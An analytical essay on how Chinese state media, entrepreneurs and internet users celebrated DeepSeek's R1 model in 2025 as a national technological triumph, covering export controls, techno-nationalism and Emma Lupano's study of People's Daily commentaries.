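# The Chinese Reception of DeepSeek as a National Technological Triumph

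## DeepSeek, techno-nationalism and public speech in China

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and within days R1's success abroad was major news in China. State outlets, bloggers, entrepreneurs and ordinary users celebrated it as proof that the country could innovate despite American limits on the sale of advanced chips. The episode also led to broader claims that this pride left less room for Chinese people who warn about the dangers of AI, and that it strengthened a Chinese narrative of an AI race that mirrors the American one. Both claims are based on interpretations of public speech, which is censored in China.

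### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. The fund's portfolio had passed 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by the end of 2021, according to a profile of Liang in Business Recorder. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would look beyond investment and "explore the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that surpass people at most economically valuable work. DeepSeek became a separate company that July.

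DeepSeek's attempt to develop original models was unusual for a Chinese firm. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said in 2023 that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and that Chinese firms should concentrate on applying existing models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, disagreed. He told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that people often put China a year or two behind the United States, but that the real gap was "the difference between originality and imitation". He was already presenting DeepSeek's work as an answer to the charge that China only copies, half a year before others celebrated it that way.

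V3, the first of the two models that matter here, is a general-purpose language model. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which lowers computing costs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This is the source of the "six million dollar" figure repeated worldwide. The same page of the report notes that the figure excludes all earlier research and trial runs.

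DeepSeek then built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, an automated process of trial and error that rewarded the model for correct answers without requiring it to imitate worked examples chosen by people. The first result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the developers started from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran reinforcement learning again. They then fine-tuned the model on both reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of building R1 from V3 as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3 itself. Rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions, so DeepSeek did save money, though less than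 the popular figure suggests.

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters. Much of the press calls it "open-source", though DeepSeek has not released its training data.

### Three releases and a stock market fall

Press accounts of January 2025 often merge three separate releases, the first of which was V3. Willison (2024) noted at the time, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, that V3's weights appeared without explanation on 25 December 2024 and the paper followed a day later. Both dates circulate because DeepSeek (2024) announced the model on 26 December.

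The phone app came second, on 13 January according to Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) and on 10 January according to other accounts. DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 15 January as "powered by" V3. DeepSeek released R1 last, on 20 January, under the permissive MIT licence, and claimed that it performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model (DeepSeek, 2025). Liang spoke at a symposium chaired by China's premier on the same day.

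Tech.co's *First Apple and Now Google* nevertheless reported that V3 and R1 launched together on 20 January, and Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) reported that the app launched in the same week as R1. The confusion is understandable, because the app's description in Apple's store still named V3 on 27 January, but the app also had a "deep thinking" mode, and DeepSeek was inviting people to try R1 through a mode of that name on its website. Someone who installed the app that week probably got V3 by default and R1 when they turned on "deep thinking".

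By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's American store, as TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025) reported. Investors sold technology shares the same day, worried that a cheap Chinese model threatened the leading AI companies. Nvidia, whose chips most of those companies depend on, fell by just under 17% and lost $592.7 billion in value, which Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025) called a one-day record. President Trump said that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). The news reached Chinese readers just before the Lunar New Year holiday, and foreigners' praise and alarm were a large part of it.

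### Why a cheap model looked like an answer to export controls

The main US export controls on China date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department moved to cut the country off from high-end chips, the machines that make them and the know-how behind both. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* recounts that the department tightened the rules substantially on 17 October 2023. US officials reasoned that powerful AI needs large numbers of the best chips, so restricting China's access to them could slow its AI development.

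Nvidia responded to the first set of export rules by making weaker versions of its chips for Chinese buyers, including the H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the speed at which its China chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The slower exchange matters most when training a large model, because thousands of chips must constantly pass results to one another. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers put much of their effort into limiting the resulting delays by having the chips compute while they communicate.

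DeepSeek's success looked like a defeat for Washington because a small company had used deliberately weakened hardware to match, or nearly match, the best American models. Chen Xi, a military affairs commentator quoted by Reuters, wrote that American containment in advanced technology had "completely failed".

That conclusion went further than the evidence supported. The H800 was legal to sell to China until the rules of October 2023, so R1 shows what good engineers could do with chips that the first version of the controls allowed. It is much weaker evidence about the tighter version, whose effects would take longer to appear. The hardware was also American, and Liang had told Waves in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never money. A fairer reading is that the controls had made Chinese AI development harder without stopping it, and had pushed DeepSeek towards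 efficiency.

Washington has since both tightened and loosened the controls. It required a licence for the H20, a later chip made for China, and then approved its sale in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes an accompanying 25% tariff as part of the same deal.

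### Techno-nationalism and its Chinese history

Techno-nationalism is the belief that a nation's technological achievements measure and secure its strength, standing and independence. The term originated in the United States. *当前技术民族主义网络传播的话语表征、社会影响与价值引领* (Zhang, Yu and Jian, 2025), a Chinese study of techno-nationalism online, traces it to a 1987 article by Robert Reich about American fears of losing technological breakthroughs to Japan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), techno-nationalists in any country treat technology as fundamental to national security and believe that a country should spread it widely at home while guarding it from others.

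In China the belief draws on the memory of the "century of humiliation", the usual Chinese name for the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949. During those years foreign powers repeatedly defeated China, took territory and dictated terms of trade. Chinese schoolchildren learn the lesson of the period as a saying, "the backward get beaten". Zhang and colleagues trace the first techno-nationalist programme to the reforms of the late nineteenth century, when officials imported Western weapons and machinery in the hope of saving the state.

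"Two Bombs, One Satellite" was the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and, in 1970, its first satellite. Soviet advisers had left in 1960, so Chinese scientists finished much of the work without them. Afra, in *DeepSeek and Destiny*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that Chinese textbooks present the missiles of Qian Xuesen, the programme's best-known scientist, as a chapter in the nation's "standing up again". People would later tell the same story about DeepSeek, in which foreigners withhold a technology and Chinese scientists build it anyway.

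DeepSeek is an unlikely hero for techno-nationalists if they guard technology closely, because it gives its best model away. Drawing on the technology writer Kevin Xu, Afra argues that many Chinese programmers feel the West regards everything they make as stolen, so they are thrilled when a foreign company, especially one in Silicon Valley, uses their code. On this view, giving R1 away was compatible with national pride because foreign adoption was the proof people wanted. The argument rests on one insider's impression of his profession, but it is consistent with how closely Chinese coverage followed the American app charts.

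The closest precedent for DeepSeek's reception was Huawei's release of a high-end smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, in August 2023. The United States had put Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2020 it barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to produce chips for the company. The phone surprised the industry, and it came out while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary responsible for the chip controls, was visiting China. The state-backed *Global Times* declared that the "extreme crackdown" on China had failed, and many Chinese internet users agreed. Reuters noted the parallel with DeepSeek immediately in January 2025. But the phone was much stronger evidence about export controls because it contained an advanced chip made in China, while DeepSeek's achievement lay in software and in the clever use of Nvidia's products. Huawei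 was also already a national champion, a company that the state and the public treat as representing China's standing in its industry, whereas few Chinese people outside the technology business had heard of DeepSeek.

### What visible enthusiasm can show

Chinese public speech reaches outside readers through official media, commercial media and social platforms. The Communist Party or the state runs the official media, which include *People's Daily*, the news agency Xinhua and the broadcaster CCTV. Their coverage is good evidence only of the message the authorities want to send. Commercial media earn their money from readers and advertising. They do much of China's best reporting on business and technology, but they need state licences, they take instructions from propaganda officials, and the rules largely keep private news sites from doing their own political reporting. Social platforms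 such as Weibo and WeChat carry posts by ordinary users, but the law holds the platforms responsible for what those users write, so the companies delete some posts, limit the reach of others and manage the lists of trending topics.

Much of the pressure behind the enthusiasm is commercial, so the state did not simply manufacture it. Zhang and colleagues complain of online outlets that chase clicks with exaggerated stories, in the style of "China's new technology has Americans panicking". Officials do not always want more pride, either. Writing with a grant from the education ministry, Zhang and colleagues judge that online techno-nationalism does more harm than good, and they urge platforms to throttle, block or even delete its irrational forms. In the week of the DeepSeek celebrations, the Zhejiang provincial media office published an essay that praised the local company and told readers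 to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism". Censorship in China can therefore restrict the most boastful posts as well as the most critical ones.

Some of the pride was sincere. Reuters interviewed a 38-year-old magazine employee in Beijing and a 24-year-old student, and both said they were proud. But nobody can infer from such interviews, or from counts of posts, what share of Chinese people felt the same way. Afra notes that Chinese users discuss politics online cautiously, and a reader living in China commented under the same essay that they had seen very little new optimism around them. Zhang and colleagues concede that research on how different groups regard techno-nationalism is lacking. Readership figures are also imprecise. Reuters reported that the Zhejiang essay had been read more than 100,000 times, but WeChat's public counter stops at that figure, so the true number could be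 slightly or much higher.

Silence is even harder to interpret. If few people on Weibo asked whether R1 was dangerous, censors may have removed the question, users may have thought it unwise to ask, or they may not have been interested. A critical article that stayed online is more informative because it shows that the subject was at least permitted.

### *Anquan*, and the people who warned of AI risk

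The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and translators have to pick one. In AI policy it often refers to control of content and information. A February 2024 technical standard on the *anquan* of generative AI, for example, lists 31 risks for developers to guard against, beginning with text that violates "core socialist values". But a national framework of September 2024, whose title uses the same word, also mentions the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Depending on the context, a Chinese official who calls for DeepSeek to be *anquan* may therefore be concerned about forbidden political answers, leaks of personal data, or frontier AI risk. Specialists use that last term for severe harm from the most capable models, including help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control.

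By the end of 2024, a small but well-placed group of people and organisations in China had warned publicly that advanced AI could cause severe harm. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and his Tsinghua University colleagues Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan signed a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with the Western researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Zhang and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tracked Chinese safety research and explained it to foreigners. The government signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, and in July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI. China still lacked a counterpart to the AI safety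 institutes of Britain and the United States. The body it eventually presented as one, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025, while the DeepSeek celebrations were still under way.

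## How state media told the story

DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT in Apple's American store on 27 January 2025. By the next day, China was on its week-long Lunar New Year holiday, and many of the people who normally set the tone of official media were at home. Outlets for foreign audiences reacted first. CGTN, the international arm of state television, published a profile of Liang on 27 January and a commentary on American export controls on 28 January. The Italian edition of *People's Daily* followed on 31 January. Emma Lupano's *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (2025) found no commentary naming DeepSeek on the newspaper's main Chinese website before 6 February.

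### The Zhejiang essay

Over the Lunar New Year holiday, the publicity department of the Communist Party's Zhejiang committee wrote an essay about DeepSeek, which is based in the province, and posted it on its WeChat account, Zhejiang Publicity. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025), which translates the essay in full, dates it to 28 January, while Reuters dates it to the 29th. In November 2022, shortly before China dropped its strict Covid controls, the same account had published a viral article arguing that the policy was supposed to put people first and epidemic control second.

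The essay opens by praising DeepSeek for its low costs, its own technical path and its decision to share its models while some foreign companies were closing theirs. It gives the cost of R1 as $5.576 million, but that figure is for V3's final training run. It concludes that American containment cannot stop China's progress.

State media also criticized their own readers, complaining that discussion of Chinese technology swings between those who think the country is "light-years ahead" and those who think it is "decades behind". They compared technologies to the fingers of a hand, which are never all the same length, and called for both confidence and composure.

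Translators disagree about the line that foreign readers know best. Reuters translates it as a call for China to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism", while Pekingnology translates it as a call for people to transcend "a narrow, competitive mindset". The second version fits the context better, because the line follows praise for open-source models and a compliment from Jim Fan, a senior scientist at Nvidia. On that reading, the writers were objecting to treating technology as a contest between nations. Their warning against boasting comes earlier in the essay and does not depend on how this line is translated.

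The last part draws lessons for officials. More than half of DeepSeek's team was born after 1995, so the text calls on institutions to trust young people with more responsibility and to let talent move freely between universities, research institutes and companies. It ends by promising that Zhejiang will produce more companies of this kind. Even this text, the calmest official one of the week, moves from one firm's product to the nation's prospects and then to promoting the province.

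A provincial office can reach a national audience partly because so many offices are trying. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a Stanford research brief, describes tens of thousands of government workers making content for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers think this approach reaches a fragmented audience better than a purely central effort would. Their study covers a different platform and doesn't discuss DeepSeek, but it makes the Zhejiang essay's success less surprising.

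### CGTN, Global Times and CCTV

State outlets with a foreign audience made less effort to sound composed. They most often attacked "small yard, high fence", the American phrase for guarding a small set of sensitive technologies very tightly. CGTN's *DeepSeek cracks the 'high walls and small courtyards'* (2025) cited the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes* as evidence of DeepSeek's strength, and argued that American attempts to keep the lead through isolation were failing. It concluded that the future lay in "collaboration, not competition".

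On 28 January, *Global Times* quoted Ma Zhihua, a telecoms industry observer, who called DeepSeek's success proof that four years of controls under President Biden had failed. Ma added, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China*, that China and the United States now had more room to complement each other.

A week later, the Global Times editorial *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025) presented DeepSeek as confirmation that sanctions drive innovation, and told Washington never to underestimate the ingenuity of the Chinese people. It ended by proposing that China and the United States work together on ethical standards for AI, rules for cross-border data, and cyberattacks. It did not mention that DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's chips, which would have complicated the argument.

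CCTV portrayed DeepSeek as the target of attacks from the United States. On 29 January Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the broadcaster, reported that a cyberattack on DeepSeek had begun on 3 January and peaked that Monday and Tuesday. The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025) relays the claim that, at the peak, American internet addresses were used for a brute-force attack, in which a program tries huge numbers of possible passwords. A security expert told CCTV that all the attacking addresses were in the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media* (2025). An address identifies only the machine that sent the traffic, which an attacker could have rented or hijacked from anywhere in the world, so the evidence was too thin to blame Americans, let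 alone their government.

### The *People's Daily* commentaries

Lupano's study shows what the party's main newspaper told its domestic readers after the holiday. Lupano, who teaches Chinese language and culture at the University of Cagliari, was briefly a visiting reporter at *People's Daily* in 2009. She searched the paper's Chinese website for the word "DeepSeek" over two months and collected 27 commentaries, roughly 65,000 characters in total. She compared these with the 15 articles that the Italian edition published in the same period, about 5,200 words in total.

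Lupano used keyness to choose which words to read closely. Keyness compares how often a word appears in the texts under study with how often it appears in a large reference collection, in this case Chinese web pages from 2017. A phrase that occurred 50 times per 100,000 words in the commentaries and once per 100,000 words in the reference collection would score very high, while a word like "and" would score low because it is common everywhere.

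The top-scoring term was "Chinese-style modernisation", the party's name for its path of development, followed closely by "non-state economy" and its synonyms. In Lupano's reading, the commentators were giving private companies a mission to serve the country's modernisation on the party's terms. One piece told entrepreneurs that material wealth comes and goes while "spiritual wealth" lasts. Another, of 18 March, credited the Communist Party with mastering the "key" to an innovative China.

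The choice of reference collection slightly weakens the first result. "Chinese-style modernisation" became a central party slogan only in 2022, so it would stand out against web pages from 2017 in almost any *People's Daily* commentary of 2025, whatever its subject. Comparing the DeepSeek commentaries with others the newspaper published in the same months would have better shown what was special about its treatment of DeepSeek.

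DeepSeek gets surprisingly little space in these texts, and Liang gets even less. Only the first commentary, from 6 February, discusses the company's technical advances and talented staff, and only that one quotes prominent people in China and abroad to support a triumphant tone. The others mostly treat DeepSeek as one example of a general trend. Lupano concludes that they present one company's achievement as the whole country's, and recalls finding the same pattern in earlier coverage of the retailer Suning's purchase of the football club Inter Milan.

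A search for "DeepSeek" also catches articles that mention the company in passing, and Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs on 17 February produced a run of commentaries about the private economy. Some of the neglect of Liang may simply reflect these commentaries' focus on economic policy.

Some official media did write about Liang. Zhao (2025), in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek*, profiled him at length for CGTN, drawing on his old interviews and including his view that innovation needs as little intervention and management as possible. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the party holds the key. But Zhao was writing in English for foreigners, so Lupano's finding may still hold for the commentaries Chinese readers saw.

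Lupano's second group of words centres on *qiangguo*, literally "strong country" and often translated as "powerhouse". Party writers apply it to science and technology, culture, education and transport, but always as something China has yet to become. For now they prefer to call China a *daguo*, or "major country". A piece of 26 February uses both words, describing China as a major country in science and technology that is moving towards being a strong one. Lupano suggests that this plays down China's ambitions and also justifies the party's continued rule, since the goal remains unfinished. It may also just reflect the official timetable, because the party's target date for becoming a strong country in science and technology is 2035, which was still ten years away.

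The third group concerns openness, and here the commentators did draw on DeepSeek's actual decisions. They emphasized the free release of its models more than any technical feature. They contrasted this with the American "small yard, high fence", a phrase they applied both to government policy and to the secrecy of companies such as OpenAI, although OpenAI keeps its models closed by its own choice. Merging the two let the commentators present one company's free download as China's reply to both.

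### From one company to a national moral

One commentary, about the "six little dragons of Hangzhou", shows this step by step. Internet users coined the name in early 2025 for DeepSeek and five other local firms. Unitree's robots had just danced at the Spring Festival Gala, the country's most-watched television show. DEEP Robotics makes robot dogs, BrainCo works on brain-computer interfaces, Manycore Tech built a huge dataset of indoor scenes, and Game Science created the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The Hangzhou government published an English version of the commentary on a city website in March, titled *'Six Little Dragons of Hangzhou' usher in new era of technological innovation* (2025). Several of its passages closely match passages Lupano quotes from *People's Daily* commentaries of 18 and 19 February, so it is probably a condensed translation.

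The writer starts with a real achievement, DeepSeek's release of open-weight models that made AI cheaper to use. The writer then groups the company with the other five, so that its success becomes a "phenomenon" not credited to any one company, and presents that phenomenon as evidence of "China's capacity" to produce world-leading firms. In the Chinese text, the credit goes to "Chinese companies and the Chinese people".

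The article then argues that the companies' rise shows China can overcome foreign patents and technological chokepoints "through autonomous innovation". It says the six firms embody "technological egalitarianism", and the Chinese version describes their papers and products as essentially public goods that can benefit every country. The article ends by asking whether nations should choose decoupling or shared progress, and the Chinese version adds that China has already answered with action.

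Each step in the argument goes a little beyond what the previous one proved. "Autonomous" overstates the independence of a model trained on American chips. "Public goods" fits DeepSeek's free models but hardly fits Unitree's robots, which are for sale. The article also mentions that officials in other cities were asking why no such companies had emerged there. All six dragons were based in Hangzhou, which is odd if the national system produced them.

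Local governments concluded that they should develop "small dragons" of their own. *China Daily* took up the theme as early as 12 February in *China calls for more 'small dragons'* (Wu, 2025). A commentary on the Chinese website of *Global Times* credited Hangzhou's officials. It cited a district that offered companies like Game Science rent subsidies of up to 100% for three years, and a local investment that rescued Unitree when it had run out of money. DeepSeek fits that account less well because it was funded by the profits of a hedge fund.

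By the end of the year, the nickname had become an official category. Zhejiang Daily (2025) reported that the province had named 96 companies as its first "new little dragons" of technology, 59 of them in Hangzhou. To qualify, according to Chen (2026), a company must be between three and ten years old, spend heavily on research, increase its revenue or valuation by more than 30% a year, and be able to replace key foreign technology with a domestic version.

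Xinhua chose DeepSeek's Chinese name, which roughly means "seeking in depth", as one of its entries of the year. Zhejiang Daily used the private firm's name to praise local government, saying that it described the company's work on basic technology and, even more, the way the city organised innovation.

### A louder tone abroad

Lupano expected official media to address foreign readers differently, and found that they did. The Italian articles share the main themes of the Chinese ones, including the attack on American "high walls" and the habit of crediting the nation, but they are more dramatic. They describe a "sharp decline" in American shares, "record results" from DeepSeek and "alarm bells" for American industry, and they present Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's model on its own platform as an admission of DeepSeek's strength. They also quote admiring foreigners far more often.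 Lupano points to war metaphors, such as a line about DeepSeek shaking the "invincibility" of the American technology industry, and notes that the Chinese commentaries avoid openly confrontational language.

The contrast is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The Italian edition published so few opinion pieces that Lupano had to add news reports, while the Chinese texts are all commentaries. A report on a stock market crash will naturally contain sharp declines and alarm bells, and the line about invincibility comes from one such report, which attributes the view to analysts. The Italian sample has only 15 short articles, and two journalists regularly sign the edition's pieces, so much of the tone may be theirs. Lupano's article only summarises the Italian analysis, which a separate paper will present in full.

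Other evidence confirms that the state promoted DeepSeek energetically abroad as well as at home. Graphika, a New York firm that analyses online influence campaigns, found Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media spreading the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance. They posted on X, Facebook and Instagram, and on the Chinese platforms Weibo and Toutiao. According to Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, Graphika saw a small rise in discussion on X just after R1's release on 20 January and a much larger one from that Friday, three days before the stock market fell. Official accounts were therefore early, but Graphika did not show that they caused the excitement, and American investors and engineers had their own reasons to talk about a cheap and powerful model.

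### The claim that China does not seek dominance

Official writers celebrated DeepSeek while denying that China's aims were selfish. The *People's Daily* commentary of 26 February said China was not building up its science "to compete for the so-called 'global scientific and technological dominance'", nor to keep the results for itself. Other outlets carried the same idea. *DeepSeek and Chinese model* (Xin, 2025), a commentary by a regular Xinhua contributor, offered open-source development as an alternative path for the world and ended with what Xin called DeepSeek's motto, "Into the unknown -- together." *DeepSeek reflects China's vision for inclusive growth* (Zhang Weiwei, 2025) was still making the case in *China Daily* in May, so the theme outlasted the two months that Lupano studied.

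The most elaborate and most recent version is People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published in July. *Beyond Sputnik* rejects any comparison with the Soviet satellite of 1957, which set off a space race with the United States. It says that Chinese civilisation has always valued harmony and develops technology for everyone's benefit, "not to outcompete rival powers". It then lists the principles of a "DeepSeek ethos" and supports them with statements that Xi made in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek did not exist in 2022, so the article was using the company to illustrate a doctrine that predated it.

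Official writers have found it hard to deny that AI is a race without also reporting how well China is doing in it. Yu (2025), in *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, credited DeepSeek in a single sentence with demonstrating both China's "leading role" in spreading AI and its vision of openness. Science and Technology Daily's *China's Sci-tech Innovation Leads the Way* (2026) marked the anniversary of R1 by citing a forecast that Huawei and other local firms would take 80% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2026 while Nvidia's share fell to 8%. What appears to be the Chinese version of that article adds that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in worldwide downloads, with 17% of the total. Lupano notices a similar tension in the *People's Daily* commentaries, where China speaks for the developing world but is repeatedly shown helping, enabling and empowering it from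 above. These examples do not settle whether the disclaimers are sincere or whether they amount to a race narrative of a different kind.

### Why official media held back

Official caution mostly affected the tone of the coverage. *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), a column by a senior researcher at *China Daily*, urges calm but also calls China's rise "unstoppable". The Zhejiang essay likewise urges readers to stop shouting about the success but does not question it.

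They explained that swings between triumph and despair are neither objective nor rational when progress comes step by step. A government may also find steady confidence more useful than a mood that changes with the headlines, though the writers did not say so. There were also grounds for caution, since even Huanqiu's *中国AI的当下与未来*, an exuberant 2026 article on how China is turning from a follower into a country that sets the terms, concedes that Chinese AI hardware remains a generation behind.

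Fear of the American response probably also encouraged restraint in official coverage. The *Global Times* editorial listed tariffs, export controls and intellectual property claims as possible responses, and the US Commerce Department was already looking into whether DeepSeek had used banned chips. Boasting about beating the controls would have helped Americans who wanted stricter ones. Official writers did not give this reason, so it is inferred from timing and motive, and the louder tone of outlets aimed at foreigners is some evidence against it.

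Domestic politics may also explain the modest treatment of DeepSeek, which Lupano links to the humility that the party expects of entrepreneurs. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the finance company of Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, soon after Ma criticised the banking system. Several years of tighter supervision followed. Commentators who had seen this had good reason to praise the nation before a businessman.

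Direct orders could also explain the caution. Outsiders usually learn of propaganda officials' instructions to newsrooms only through leaks. A limited search in English found no leaked instructions or deleted articles about DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence against such orders because many such documents circulate only in Chinese. *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025), from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism, deals with censorship in the chatbot's own answers. It also notes that Chinese reporters defied an early propaganda directive after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Even a leaked order would therefore not prove that every newsroom obeyed.

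Party language relies on *tifa*, fixed phrases that officials and journalists repeat almost word for word, and "strong country" is part of one. An experienced commentator writing about a successful Chinese company already knows which phrases to use, so similar wording in different outlets does not prove that they were following an order.

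## How entrepreneurs and the public celebrated

The best-known phrase of the DeepSeek celebrations came from Feng Ji, co-founder of the video game developer Game Science and producer of *Black Myth: Wukong*. He wrote on Weibo in late January 2025 that DeepSeek might be a technological achievement on the scale of *guoyun*, or national destiny. He added "So lucky! So happy!" and marvelled that the breakthrough had come from "a pure Chinese company", according to Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs*.

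*Guoyun* combines the Chinese characters for "nation" and "fortune". Traditional cosmology tied the fortune of the state to the movements of the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. Afra associated the word with television dramas about imperial China until it began to appear more and more often on social media. Party leaders also use it, but without the astrological meaning, as when Xi Jinping told the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2018 that reform "concerns national destiny". Feng's word was therefore grand and slightly old-fashioned, and the party had no obvious reason to object to it.

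### How the phrase spread

Feng said only that DeepSeek "may" be such an achievement, but Afra's retelling drops the "may", which makes Feng's post sound bolder than it was. Editors were also cautious, phrasing both headlines that Afra quotes as questions. One was about whether DeepSeek can "really change the nation's destiny", which let editors use the phrase without vouching for it.

Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the security software company Qihoo 360, drew his comparison from American superhero films. According to Afra, he presented DeepSeek as a key player in a Chinese "AI Avengers Team" facing American dominance. Unlike Feng's reference to the country's fortunes, this comparison implies an opponent. It also leaves room for other Chinese companies to share the credit.

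Academics and investors made larger claims. Liu Dian of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that America's weakening hold on AI and the fall in its stock market signalled a new world order. ThePrint's *DeepSeek is the dawn of a new world order, say the Chinese* (2025), an Indian opinion column, quotes Liu and two Chinese fund managers. One said DeepSeek had eased worries at home and spread panic among American companies, and the other said it made China a global leader in AI. Both managed funds with technology or the internet in their names, so they stood to gain if other investors agreed.

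Some of the excitement in business was about DeepSeek beating other Chinese firms and had little to do with America. Wu Shichun, the founding partner of the investment firm Plum Ventures, told an audience at Tsinghua University that even China's biggest technology companies now looked like stepping stones for DeepSeek. TMTPost's *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* reports that Wu also mocked some Chinese AI start-ups as "unipigs", meaning unicorns that raise a lot of money and earn little.

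On Weibo, many users enjoyed America's discomfort. Hu Xijin, the former editor-in-chief of *Global Times*, wrote that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America's invincibility in high tech". Another user wrote that Washington's chip controls had failed and hurt Americans more than their enemy. The most popular joke was the chatbot's own answer to a question about why Nvidia's shares had plunged. It listed six causes, including interest rates and Nvidia's high valuation, and concluded that the fall had "nothing to do with DeepSeek". Gulf News reported that Hu was among those who shared the answer.

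On Lunar New Year's Eve, 28 January, a reply to the talk of national destiny circulated, falsely attributed to Liang Wenfeng. It described DeepSeek as merely "standing on the shoulders of giants" and adding a few screws to the edifice of Chinese language models. According to the reply, the true national destiny lay in "a group of stubborn fools" building bridges to the future out of code. Many people believed Liang had written it and shared it, but he said nothing publicly about the excitement.

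Afra thinks the forgery spread because people wanted a Chinese technologist to sound humble and persistent, without the combative "wolf warrior" style of Chinese nationalism. This is plausible, since the Zhejiang essay calling for composure also found a large audience that week. But many people who shared the reply thought it came from the most talked-about man in China, and they might have shared it whatever its tone.

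### Why it took hold at Lunar New Year

DeepSeek's success came during a run of good news for Chinese technology and culture. In January, as a ban on TikTok approached in the United States, many Americans joined Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app similar to Instagram. Unitree's robots danced on the Spring Festival Gala on 28 January. The animated film *Nezha 2*, about a rebellious boy from Chinese mythology, opened the next day. It became the highest-grossing film in Chinese history on 6 February and later overtook *Inside Out 2* as the highest-grossing animated film worldwide.

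Feng's post appeared before the film opened, so *Nezha 2* cannot have inspired the talk of national destiny, though it probably helped to keep it going. Of the three events, only the arrival of the Americans on Xiaohongshu clearly came first. People then began to treat the events as signs of the same thing. Afra's list of signs also includes a new marriage law.

Journalists did this as well. Chen Bing (2025), in *从OpenAI到DeepSeek*, a cover story for the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly*, admitted that an AI model and a cartoon had nothing to do with each other, but argued that their creators shared a rebellious spirit. Chen summed this up with a line associated with Nezha, "my fate is up to me, not heaven". That is close to the opposite of the original sense of *guoyun* ("national destiny"), in which heaven decides. The contradiction didn't seem to bother anyone, which suggests that most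 people were using the term loosely, to mean that things were going well for China.

Afra traces the mood to the pandemic, when China's strict lockdowns separated families and delayed medical treatment, and many people talked of emigrating. Afra did not see their parents for two years and considered never going back. In Afra's account, people wanted reassurance after these experiences, and the idea of national destiny let them see their hardships as part of a story that ends well. Zhang and Lbova (2025), in *Deepseek (AI) within the Framework of Chinese Technological Nationalism*, point to an older resentment over China's technological backwardness in modern times. Either explanation could be right, but both would fit almost any Chinese success after 2022, so they don't explain why DeepSeek caused so much more excitement than others.

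Chen Changhua, a strategist at the research firm Aletheia Capital, noted in *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China's Economy?* (2025) that some earlier Chinese advances had little to do with people's daily lives. DeepSeek had received little state money compared with the big national chip projects, and its core staff came from ordinary families and had studied at Chinese universities. Chen called this a classic David and Goliath story.

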